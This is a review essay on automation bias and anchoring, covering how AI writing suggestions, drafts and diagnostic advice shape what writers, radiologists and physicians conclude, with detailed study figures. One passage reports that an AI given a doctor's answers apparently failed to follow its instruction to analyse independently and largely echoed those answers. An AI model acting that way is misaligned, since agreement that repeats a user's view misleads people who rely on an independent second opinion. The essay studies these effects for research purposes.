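Someone writing an essay can reject a suggested sentence and still write about its subject, whereas a label is either the machine's or it isn't. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested sentences in favour of social media, some had one that suggested sentences against it, and some wrote alone. The assistants shifted the opinions people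 expressed in their posts and those they held afterwards, often without their noticing.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) analysed logs of 1,291 writing sessions from that experiment to see how the shift came about. They sorted the suggestions and the essays into 20 topics. The favourable assistant mostly suggested topics such as global connections and access to information, while the critical one suggested addiction, bullying and loneliness. Essays written with each assistant leaned toward the topics it suggested. People who wrote with either assistant also covered a narrower range of topics than those who wrote alone.

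Writers took an average of 31% of their text from the assistant but spent only about 7.5% less time writing, finishing in roughly 250 seconds instead of 269. Suggestions appeared whenever someone stopped typing for about two seconds and were on screen for around 110 seconds per session. Bhat and colleagues estimate that people spent at least 37 of those seconds evaluating them. Writers who pause to think will probably read the suggested sentence before finishing their thought.

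The researchers also interviewed 19 new participants while replaying recordings of their writing. One disagreed with suggestions in favour of social media and began to argue against them. Another had planned to write mainly about the benefits but accepted several criticisms because they "weren't wrong", and so discussed fake news and harassment. A third was sure that the assistant had had no influence, because they had turned down some of its suggestions.

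The usual measures of reliance would miss this kind of influence. If the assistant suggests "Social media brings people together" and the writer replaces it with "Social media drives people apart", the change counts as a rejection in the acceptance rate and as several edits in the translation edit rate (TER). But the writer might never have raised the subject without the suggestion. Similarly, a doctor who deletes a drafted diagnosis of anxiety might use the rest of the note to explain why it isn't anxiety, leaving less room for other possibilities.

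The evidence about rejected suggestions comes mostly from what a few people remembered in interviews. Bhat and colleagues also report that the more suggestions someone saw on a topic, the more likely that topic was to appear in their essay, even after accounting for text they had accepted. This link is hard to interpret because the assistant continued whatever the person had typed, so someone who had begun a sentence about bullying would get suggestions about bullying. The difference between the favourable and critical groups doesn't have this problem, because the writers didn't choose their assistant.

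The assistants were also deliberately one-sided and ran on GPT-3, a much older model than those now in use. A neutral assistant would presumably push people less consistently in one direction, but it could still draw them away from points they would have thought of themselves. Because the question was a matter of opinion, the experiment shows that suggestions changed what people wrote, but not that they made the writing less accurate.

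### Editing good and bad drafts

*How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026) compared writing from scratch with editing complete AI drafts. Its 30 participants, none of whom had done the task before, wrote audio descriptions, the spoken narration that tells blind viewers what is happening in a video. Each participant described five videos of about two minutes: one from scratch, two by editing drafts the AI had produced when simply told to describe the scene, and two by editing drafts that followed professional guidelines and took account of the dialogue.

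| | From scratch | Simple draft | Guideline-based draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, easier videos | 38 minutes | 30 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Average time, harder videos | – | 32 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Descriptions deleted per session | – | 11.3 | 1.1 |
| Text edits per session | – | 5.6 | 2.4 |

Nobody described the harder videos from scratch, because that would have made the sessions too long. On the easier videos, the better draft cut the time by almost two-thirds compared with describing them from scratch. The simple draft saved about eight minutes, but that difference is statistically significant only if you assume beforehand that a draft can't slow people down.

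The participants didn't simply accept the drafts they were given. Of their wording revisions to the simple drafts, 46% substantially changed the information, compared with 34% for the guideline-based drafts. They also deleted ten times as many descriptions from the simple drafts, but many of those deletions were made because the AI had produced too many descriptions. One simple draft, for a video about neuroscience, had 63 descriptions where the guideline-based version had 12, and it accounted for nearly two-thirds of all deletions from the simple drafts. The two kinds of draft differed in length and timing as well as in accuracy, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of factual mistakes.

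In both conditions, more than 80% of the deleted descriptions repeated something in a nearby description. Only 19 of the 664 deletions from the simple drafts, about 3%, removed a description because it was untrue, and none of the 55 deletions from the better drafts did. People could also have fixed false statements by rewriting them, so these counts don't show how often they left errors uncorrected. But Do and colleagues found that participants sometimes left subtle inaccuracies in place, so someone who deleted many descriptions could still have missed a false one. They also found that the draft's wording could anchor participants' later edits.

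## Whether it matters that the suggestion comes first

A machine's suggestion can come first in several ways. A doctor may read a drafted diagnosis before thinking about the case. A translator may see three versions of a phrase, with one at the top. A system may do well on its first few documents, so that people trust it too much when it later makes mistakes. Showing the draft later won't help someone who already trusts the system too much, and shuffling a list won't help when there is only one draft. Researchers therefore run different experiments, which vary when the AI's answer appears, which option is at the top, or when the mistakes occur.

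### When the AI answers before the person

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared two ways of showing AI estimates to 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. An AI tool estimated the probability of each finding and marked those at 60% or more with a red triangle. Eleven radiologists saw these estimates together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses first, then saw the estimates and could change their answers.

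| | AI shown with the X-ray | AI shown after a provisional answer |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnoses that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings that radiologists marked as present | 71% | 65% |
| The same, for findings just above the 60% threshold | 48% | 40% |
| Findings just below the threshold that radiologists marked as present | 20% | 25% |

Overall agreement with the AI was similar because most findings are absent from most X-rays, and radiologists and the AI usually agree when a finding is absent. The difference is clearer near the AI's threshold, where findings had almost the same estimated probability but only those above the threshold had a red triangle. Radiologists who saw the AI from the start were 28 percentage points more likely to mark a finding as present if it had a triangle. For those who answered first, the gap was 15 points. They rarely changed their answers,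 so most of their gap probably came from differences between the findings. The effect of seeing the triangle early is therefore the difference between the two gaps, about 13 points.

The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses afterwards, 47 of them to add a finding that the AI had flagged. They ended up marking 65% of the roughly 1,160 findings the AI had flagged for this group, so they must have marked about 61% before seeing its advice. Radiologists who saw the advice from the start marked 71%, ten points more than the first group had marked unaided, although this compares different people.

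On findings where radiologists usually agree with each other, those who saw the AI's output early were 96% accurate when the AI was right, compared with 94% for those who answered first. When the AI was wrong, they were 62% accurate, compared with 66%. The groups were small, so the difference when the AI was wrong could be due to chance. Overall accuracy was 91% for those who saw the output early and 90% for those who answered first, but this is a poor measure because someone who marked every finding absent would have scored 93%.

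The order hardly mattered for findings that need immediate care. Radiologists marked 67% of these when the AI flagged them from the start and 65% when they answered first. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people put more effort into the critical findings, but they chose to analyze these findings only after seeing the main results.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested both orders with 70 American doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. The doctors worked through up to six written cases in an hour, giving possible diagnoses, evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and next steps. Twenty-seven of them saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases, then pasted the case and their answers into the system, which was meant to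 produce its own analysis and a synthesis comparing the two. After reading these, they had to revise or explicitly keep their answers.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors who answered first, before seeing the AI's analysis | 75% |
| The same doctors, after seeing it | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| The AI alone | 87% |

(The abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which appears to be the median.)

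The three-point difference between the two orders has a confidence interval of −1.7 to 7.6 points. Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a ten-point difference, so either order could still have a smaller but useful advantage. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16). This was one of several secondary comparisons, and the test appears to treat a doctor's cases as independent, so the evidence is weaker than the interval suggests.

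Unlike the radiologists, these doctors often changed their minds. Among those who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. This may be partly because they received arguments and a critique of their own answers, while the radiologists saw only probabilities and flags. The doctors also had to decide whether to revise each answer. But the trial can't show how well they would resist a bad suggestion, because the AI was usually right and the researchers planted no errors.

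### When the doctor's answer influences the AI

A second opinion is most useful when it is independent. Everett and colleagues instructed their system to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but it received those answers in the same message. After reading the transcripts, they suspected that it was not following the instruction.

To check, they took 29 cases from each group and counted how often the AI's supposedly independent analysis contained all three of a doctor's diagnoses. It did in 48% of the cases where the AI had received the doctor's answers. They also compared analyses the AI had written without seeing any doctor's answers with the diagnoses of doctors who had worked on the same case, and only 3% contained all three. For recommended next steps, the AI's analysis included all of the doctor's suggestions 52% of the time when it had received the doctor's answers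 and 24% of the time when it had not.

The researchers thought of the check after the trial, and it covered only two of the six cases, but the difference in diagnoses is large. They did not test whether the doctor's answer also distorted the synthesis, which was supposed to consider both views.

A doctor who answers first and then finds that the AI agrees may therefore gain confidence from a response that partly repeats the doctor's own answer. The AI could instead analyse the case without seeing the doctor's answers, and the software could still hide that analysis until the doctor had answered.

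### What people gain and lose by answering first

Answering first gives people a record of what they thought without the machine. If a wrong diagnosis ends up in the notes, the record shows whether the doctor reached it alone or adopted it from the AI. The experiment with radiologists also suggests that people who answer first adopt fewer wrong suggestions but also pass up correct ones.

People who answer before seeing the AI's suggestion may also pay less attention when it disagrees with them. When radiologists saw a finding that the AI had not flagged, those who had the AI's estimates from the start wanted a colleague's opinion 11% of the time, compared with 6% of the time for those who answered first. For critical findings, the figures were 22% and 9%. Some radiologists never asked for a second opinion, so these averages depend heavily on a few people. Still, disagreeing with the AI might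 have prompted some of them to check a diagnosis they would otherwise have simply recorded.

Answering before seeing the AI's suggestion didn't add much time. Radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray in both groups. The doctors in Everett's trial took 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 when the AI did, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the procedure, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became significant.

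People may still dislike the extra step. The radiologists who answered first found the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% for the other group. They also rated it 2.5 out of 7 for speeding up their work, while the other group rated it 4.2, even though both groups took about the same time. The doctors in Everett's study were happy with either order, and at least 95% of each group said they would use the tool in their daily work. They had volunteered for a study of AI, so they probably liked such tools more than most doctors do.

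Earlier experiments with non-experts had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite one in which answering before seeing the advice slightly improved predictions, one in which it made no difference, and one in which it reduced reliance on wrong advice.

A translator who answered before seeing the draft would have to translate from scratch, which removes most of the reason for having a draft. A doctor reviewing a drafted clinical note could more easily write down the diagnosis and main treatment before opening the note. This would protect the most important decisions but not the rest of the text. Just looking at the source first may not be enough. In a study by Volkart and colleagues, translation students who looked at it briefly, without writing anything, corrected no more errors than when they saw the draft first.

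### The option at the top of a list

Some tools offer several translations, replies or pieces of code and put the one they rate highest at the top. If people usually choose it, they may be favouring the position, or it may simply be the best option. Researchers can find out by changing the order at random. Suppose a translation tool offers two versions of a phrase, one better than the other, and puts each at the top half the time:

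| | Better version at the top | Weaker version at the top |
|---|---|---|
| Translators who choose the better version | 70% | 50% |
| Translators who choose the weaker version | 30% | 50% |

If the tool always put the better version at the top, its usage records would show a 40-point advantage for the top option, with no way to tell how much of it came from position and how much from quality. Testing both orders separates the two. Averaged across both orders, the top option wins 60% of the time, a 20-point advantage from position, and the better version also wins 60% of the time, a 20-point advantage from quality.

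People often infer a preference for the top option without shuffling the order of the options. Even shuffling does not show why position matters. If the top option takes one keystroke to accept and the next takes two, participants may choose the top one to save effort. To rule this out, the experimenter would have to make every option equally easy to select.

In *Statistical Machine Translation Support Improves Human Adjective Translation* (2012), Kremer, Hartung and colleagues tested how a list of suggestions influenced people's translations, but not whether the order of the list mattered. They analysed the answers of 85 German speakers, none of them professional translators, who were asked to translate 30 English adjectives in sentences. For 20 of the adjectives, participants saw three suggestions from a machine translation system, either as single words or together with a translation of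 the noun. The suggestions always appeared in the system's order, and the researchers did not report how often people chose the suggestion in each position.

Without suggestions, 41.6% of the participants' translations were words the system would not have offered. This fell to about 13% when participants could see a list of suggestions. The true drop may have been larger, because the researchers compared the unaided answers with both kinds of list combined, which gave those answers more words to match. They also removed the fastest 15% of answers, which may have included suggestions copied straight away.

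The lists raised the mean translation rating, on a scale from 1 to 3, from 2.53 without suggestions to 2.60 with single words and 2.65 with nouns included. But 23 of the 85 participants never went beyond the suggestions, and some of the lists were poor. For "a great kick", some people chose *groß* ("big"), which received 1.5, while others came up with *kräftig* ("powerful"), which received 2.67. For lists that at least one participant rejected entirely, the participants' own words averaged about 2.4, and the suggestions that others chose averaged about 2.2.

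Shuffling the list would not have helped with "a great kick", because none of the suggestions was as good as *kräftig*. The list can therefore matter even if people read all of it and don't favor the top suggestions.

### Early experience with a system

In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) tested whether people rely more on a system when they see its strengths first. They gave 110 students a tool for searching 30 cooking videos and asked them to check whether kitchen staff were following rules such as "Carrots are only cut on rectangular cutting boards". The system recognised some things well, such as carrots, and others badly, such as pineapples. About half the students started with four rules that the system handled well, and the rest started with four that it handled badly. All the students checked all eight rules.

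Students who saw the system's strengths first made more mistakes than those who saw its weaknesses first, but the second group underestimated how well the system recognised the things it was good at. Some students in each group also saw explanations of the system's answers. The explanations did not reduce their errors, but did make them more confident when predicting what the system would do. Students got only about 60% of these predictions right, with or without explanations.

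Nourani and colleagues conclude that a good first impression led to over-reliance. They inferred reliance from the errors and from students' own reports of how much they had used the explanations, but did not count how often students accepted a wrong answer from the system. The number of searches did not differ between the two orders, though it might have if one group had checked the system more thoroughly. Fatigue could also explain the errors, because students who began with the easy rules did the hard ones last.

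In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (2026), Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues measured agreement more directly in two experiments with 713 people. Participants saw blurred photographs in which an AI had supposedly drawn a box around a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it.

In the first experiment, everyone judged the same 40 images, and the AI was right on 60% of them. For one group, its accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second. For another it fell from 80% to 40%, and for a third it stayed the same. When the AI's box was wrong and the face was hard to see, the final boxes of the group that saw most of the errors early overlapped with the AI's by 19% on average, compared with 24% in the other two groups. This small effect is in the direction Nourani and colleagues would expect. It did not appear on easy images, and the three groups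 were about equally accurate overall.

In the second experiment, the AI was right on 40%, 60% or 80% of the images in the first session, depending on the group. Everyone then saw the same images in a second session, and the groups agreed with the AI to about the same extent. But the researchers had told participants that the model had been updated between sessions, which gave them a reason to set aside their earlier impression. The result doesn't show what would happen if someone used an unchanged system for months and came to expect it to be right.

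Beck and colleagues also found no effect of making the first three suggestions all correct or all incorrect. Pesenti and colleagues' experiments are larger than Nourani's and measure agreement better, so early experience probably has only a small effect in short tasks like these.

Professionals may respond differently, because they are more likely to notice a system's mistakes. Nourani and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a bad first impression lowered trust among people who knew the subject, while novices adjusted their trust as they went. That experiment measured trust, which may not predict how many errors a professional would miss.

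### Anchoring or trust in the machine?

Researchers have described several of these effects as anchoring, but the term fits some better than others. The effect in Nourani's study is closer to trust, because the students did not start from a number or a sentence and adjust it. A correct answer about carrots gave them no answer about pineapples, so any influence it had must have come through their opinion of the system.

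Collins, in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, asks whether following an AI's advice is anchoring at all. He discusses a 2022 paper in which Rastogi and colleagues proposed that people stop exploring other possibilities once an AI has given its decision. In one of their experiments, online workers predicted whether students would pass a class, using information about the students and a statistical model's recommendation. A worker who followed the recommendation might have failed to consider the alternative, or sensibly assumed that the model was better at the task.

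*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, compared people's estimates before and after they received an AI's advice. Their final estimates moved towards the AI's, and more so under time pressure. The study uses this shift to measure both anchoring and dependence on automation, so it can't separate them. Because the participants had already made their own estimates, they may have been taking advice rather than anchoring. Röseler and colleagues found that time pressure had no clear effect on ordinary anchoring, which is another hint that the shift had a different cause.

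Fogliato's experiment does better because both groups knew the same AI was advising them. A general belief that the AI was reliable can't easily explain why its flags had more influence when people saw them earlier. But the difference could still have arisen either because seeing the flags early drew people towards them, or because recording an answer first made people reluctant to reopen a finished case. To separate these explanations, researchers could add a group that studies the X-ray for a minute, without recording an answer, before seeing the AI's estimates.

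A more decisive test would give two groups the same draft at the same moment, telling one group that a person wrote it and the other that a machine did. Both groups would also be told that the two sources are equally accurate, because otherwise they might reasonably check one more than the other. A third group would work without a draft. Suppose the draft contains a mistake that 10% of the third group make on their own, and that the mistake survives in 30% of the texts when the draft is labelled as human and 35% when it is labelled as machine-written. Having a draft would then account for 20 percentage points and the machine label for only five. A lower survival rate under the machine label would suggest that people were more wary of machines.

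Schroeder and colleagues nearly ran this test, and their annotators followed the suggested tags even when the list didn't mention AI. But the researchers did not tell any group that a person had chosen the tags, so the experiment can't show whether people would have followed a human's suggestions as closely.

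## Doctors reviewing suggestions with planted errors

Doctors may follow bad advice from a person about as readily as bad advice from a machine. Sánchez describes an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it to either an AI system or a human expert. The advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount either way. They could measure the drop because they knew the advice was wrong. Other researchers have planted errors in AI suggestions to find out how many of the errors doctors miss.

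### What planted errors can measure

Researchers who plant errors can measure undercorrection by counting, but they must first define being misled. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast imaging with doctors in specialist training, counted a response as automation bias if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. This definition includes doctors who would have made the same mistake alone, but excludes those who rejected the AI's answer and chose a different wrong one, even though the patient may be no better off.

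Undercorrection alone doesn't show how many errors would reach patients in practice. If *f* is the share of drafts that are flawed and *u* is undercorrection, then

flawed drafts sent per 1,000 = 1,000 × *f* × *u*.

If doctors miss two-thirds of flawed drafts, about 147 in every 1,000 drafts go out with an error when 22% are flawed, and about seven when 1% are. But doctors could miss more than two-thirds at the 1% rate, because people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In the three main experiments with doctors, between 22% and 50% of the suggestions in the flawed sets were wrong. Researchers use high rates for a practical reason: at 1%, each doctor would have to review about 400 drafts to encounter four errors.

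The type of error matters too, and the result for one type may be a poor guide to another. In a study by Beck and colleagues, people checking emissions figures caught most simple slips but missed most figures that broke the rules. Researchers usually plant mistakes with a clear right answer so they can score the responses. A real draft may instead contain advice that is slightly too reassuring, and two good doctors might disagree about whether to change it.

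### Replies to patients' messages

Biro and colleagues came closest to testing ordinary post-editing in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, they asked 20 practising primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to common messages from patients. It was a simulation, so no real patient received the replies. Four of the drafts contained serious errors:

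- The name of a medication had a typo.
- The guidance on Covid vaccination was out of date.
- The reply did not recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- The reply treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug.

Diabetic ketoacidosis develops when the body has too little insulin and acids build up in the blood. It can cause vomiting and stomach pain, as a stomach virus does, but it needs urgent hospital treatment and can be fatal. The draft gave general advice about stomach viruses. A parent who followed it might have kept the child at home while the condition got worse. Only five of the 20 physicians caught this error.

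They did little better with the others. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error. On average, each physician missed about two-thirds of the flawed drafts, and just one corrected all four, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. With so few participants, these shares are imprecise. The physicians all came from one hospital system, but even if they had been a random sample of primary care physicians, the 75% who missed the ketoacidosis error would be compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 53% to 89%.

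Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each flawed draft without any edits. Since 13 to 15 missed each error, between four and eight must have edited the draft and still left the error in. A hospital that counted edits as a sign of careful review would have classed those messages as carefully reviewed. These physicians may have been improving the tone, or may have stopped once the reply read well.

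A lack of medical knowledge also can't explain all the misses. A physician needs current knowledge to correct outdated vaccine guidance, but should be able to recognise a misspelt drug name. Some may have noticed the typo but left it because they thought it was harmless.

After the task, 95% of the physicians said the drafts were helpful, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 80% said it reduced their mental workload. Three-quarters (15 people) thought the drafts were safe to use, and 70% thought they were accurate. Only one person in the study had corrected every error, so at least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe had just sent a patient at least one flawed message.

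These favourable ratings are understandable. Fourteen of the 18 drafts had no planted error, so the tool could well have been helpful most of the time, and the physicians presumably didn't know what they had missed when they filled in the survey. Doctors at work may also never learn that a reply was wrong, so favourable ratings from users are poor evidence that a drafting tool is safe. Medical Economics reports that more than 100 health systems already use such tools.

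Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. This fits the idea that people grow complacent with a reliable system, but everyone in the study saw the same mix of sound and flawed drafts. To test this explanation, the researchers would have needed another group that saw a different proportion of flawed drafts.

They would also have needed a group writing replies from scratch to find out how many errors the drafts caused. A physician who hadn't heard about the new vaccine guidance might have written the old guidance unprompted, and some might have taken the child's illness for a stomach virus. If a quarter of physicians made such an error without a draft, the draft would account for 50 of the 75 percentage points. The typo probably did come from the draft, because a physician writing alone would be unlikely to misspell the same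 drug in the same way.

### Optional advice for doctors trained in AI

Physicians can also miss errors even when they have been trained in AI and can choose whether to consult it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

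Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use ordinary medical resources and could also look at recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. For 22 randomly chosen physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. The other 22 received the recommendations unchanged.

The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), describes the scoring. Physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Each part earned points, and the score was the total as a percentage. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from.

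| | Unchanged advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These figures come from the preprint. The intervals are about as wide as they would be if all 264 answers had come from different people, but each physician gave six, so the intervals may be too narrow. The difference is still well above the eight points that the researchers designed the study to detect.

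The averages may also understate how much a wrong recommendation hurts performance. They appear to cover all six cases, and half of the recommendations in the flawed group were sound. If that group did as well as the other on the three sound cases, it averaged about 62% on the flawed ones, a drop of 23 points. NEJM Clinician also reports that only about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a flawed recommendation was probably larger.

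But part of that drop may be missed benefit rather than harm. The trial compares bad AI advice with good AI advice, so it can't show how the physicians would have done alone. If they would have scored 74% without AI, about 11 of the 23 points lost on the flawed cases would be help that sound advice would have given, and the other 12 would be damage from the errors. Over all six cases, the flawed group's score of 73.3% would be almost the same as working alone.

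The 74% comes from a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, where it was the median score of physicians using ordinary resources. Physicians who also had GPT-4 scored 76%, which was not significantly better. The two trials used different physicians and cases, so Goh's figure can only illustrate the problem.

As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, which limits what it shows about training. Twenty hours of AI training didn't make these physicians immune to errors, but it may have helped. If untrained physicians had lost 20 points to the same errors, the training would have prevented six points of that loss, but if they had lost 14, as the trained physicians did, it would have prevented none. To distinguish these possibilities, a trial would have to randomly assign physicians to training as well as to flawed advice. A 2026 trial with trained physicians instead tested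 adding a warning.

General training may also address the wrong problem. A course can teach physicians that language models make mistakes in confident language, but they still have to recognise the mistake in a particular case. Skitka's students knew that their aid could fail and followed its wrong directives anyway. Checking a diagnosis can take much of the same reasoning as making one, as Sánchez suggests, so a physician who is unsure of the answer may have no easy way to check.

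### Wrong categories on mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known study of automation bias in radiology. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each to a category in BI-RADS, the standard system for classifying findings in breast images. The category helps doctors decide whether a woman needs more tests. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that they wrongly believed came from an AI. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

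| Experience | Number of radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct on the last 40 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The final column is an estimate that combines the previous two, weighted for 28 right suggestions and 12 wrong ones.

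Accuracy fell by about 60 percentage points among the inexperienced radiologists and 37 among the very experienced. These drops don't measure undercorrection directly, because a radiologist could reject the wrong suggestion and then choose another wrong category. Undercorrection among the inexperienced was at most 80%, and lower if any of them did this.

The radiologists didn't read the same images without suggestions, so we can't tell from the study how many of these mistakes they would have made anyway. Still, chance and difficult images seem unlikely to explain most of the drop. If the suggestions did no harm, inexperienced radiologists would have gotten about 80% of the 12 images wrong on their own, even though they got only 20% of the others wrong with correct suggestions.

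Many of the radiologists would have done better to accept every suggestion. The suggestions were right on 28 of the last 40 images, or 70%. The inexperienced and moderately experienced groups scored below that because they followed most of the wrong suggestions and departed from about a fifth of the right ones. They were evidently using their own judgement, but it did little to help them tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

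Following wrong suggestions looks like the larger problem because so many of the suggestions were wrong. If only one in 50 were wrong and inexperienced radiologists behaved the same way, they would make about 199 mistakes per 1,000 images by departing from right suggestions and 16 by following wrong ones. They might trust a better system more, which would lead them to reject fewer right suggestions but could also lead them to correct a smaller share of the wrong ones. These figures also count all mistakes equally, though moving an image between two neighbouring categories may do much less harm than missing a cancer.

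Sánchez notes that the study's error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The study therefore shows that radiologists can be misled, but not how often this happens in a screening clinic. Today's systems may make fewer mistakes, but the study's age matters less than it would for a test of a real model because the study measured how people responded when a suggestion was wrong.

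The presentation may have made the suggestions more convincing. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that the program showed its supposed evaluation over the image as a heat map that radiologists could turn off. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the program's credibility. In other experiments, early success had little or no effect on how much people relied on a system later, so the heat map may have mattered more. The study didn't vary the heat map or the early correct suggestions.

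A BI-RADS category is also very different from an editable draft. A category takes less effort to change, so errors might be more likely to survive in a draft. But a draft gives its reader more to check, and a clumsy or contradictory sentence might make the reader suspicious.

### What experience protects against

When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists got more than twice as many images right as inexperienced ones, yet they were no more likely to reject correct suggestions. They seem to have been better at telling which suggestions were wrong, which is appropriate reliance. If experience had only made them more suspicious of the program, they should have changed more of the correct suggestions too.

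This may be because they could see the right answer for themselves. The scores with correct suggestions don't measure the radiologists' skill, since even a poor reader could get the right category by copying the suggestion. So the very experienced group may have been much more accurate without help, and had more knowledge to check a wrong suggestion against. Minder and colleagues' subject experts, who left fewer machine errors in translated abstracts than people from translation and linguistics, may have had the same advantage.

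The groups differed most clearly when the program suggested a category that was too high, which could lead to unnecessary tests. On the study's measure of bias for these cases, the inexperienced doctors scored 4.0, the moderately experienced 2.4 and the very experienced 1.2. However, the very experienced group had only five doctors, and they still misjudged more than half of the images that came with wrong suggestions.

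*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* includes a comparison with unaided work, which the mammography study lacks. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI and rated how strongly they suspected an aneurysm, a bulge in a weakened artery. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature, such as a slight widening where an artery branches. The table shows how often readers gave these scans the lowest rating, "unremarkable".

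| Experience | Without AI | With the AI's false finding |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 readings | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

Inexperienced readers suspected an aneurysm in 23 of 30 readings when the AI had falsely marked one, compared with 11 of 30 without the AI. The false marks therefore added 12 suspicious readings, though someone who counted only the aided readings might have attributed all 23 to the AI. Without the AI, very experienced readers were as suspicious of these scans as the inexperienced ones, and the AI's marks did not change how many scans they called unremarkable. With nine readers in total, each experience level had only a few people, so one expert who was unusually resistant to the AI's marks could account for much of this result.

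Experience may protect doctors less when the AI misses something. Sánchez describes a 2026 eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues in which ten readers from England's breast-screening service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the readers detected a median of 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. Their eye movements changed only when the prompts were incorrect.

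These readers screened as part of their job, but the missing prompts still seem to have led them to miss many cancers that they could find unaided. The study was small and contained an unusually high share of AI errors, so the size of the drop may be different in a clinic. But the comparison with unaided reading makes it unlikely that the missed cancers were invisible.

An experienced reader can recognise that a false mark is on a normal artery. When the AI misses a cancer, the reader has no mark to question and has to search the rest of the image as thoroughly as they would without the AI. The physicians who read the reply about a stomach virus faced a similar task. The advice might have been reasonable for a child with a virus, so to see the danger they had to return to the parent's message and diagnose the child themselves.

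## Records and failures from systems in use

Many of the physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation sent flawed AI-drafted replies unedited. In hospitals that have introduced AI-drafted replies, staff usually don't use the drafts.

### How often clinicians use drafted replies

Mandal and colleagues (2025), in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, analysed the logs of 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. An AI tool drafted a reply to every patient message. Staff could start from the draft, start from a blank page or reply in their usual way, and they chose the draft in 19.4% of the cases where they saw one. Use rose from 12% to 20% as the tool's instructions improved. Staff never answered 80% of the messages, so many of the drafts only gave them more to read. (The 19.4% presumably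 covers only messages that got a reply. Otherwise staff would have used the draft for nearly every reply they sent.)

Replies that started from a draft took a median of 331 seconds, compared with 355 for replies written from scratch, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. But staff chose when to use drafts, and may have used them for the easier messages.

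Other hospitals have had similar results. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes a 2023 pilot at Stanford in which 162 clinicians used an average of 20% of the drafts. They saved no time but reported less mental load and exhaustion. In another system, 27 physicians used 17.5% of drafts, and use rose to 35.8% after 17 nurses joined. Only 2.6% of that system's drafts went out with few or no edits. If the 2.6% and the 17.5% refer to the same set of drafts, about one in seven of the drafts people used went out almost unchanged.

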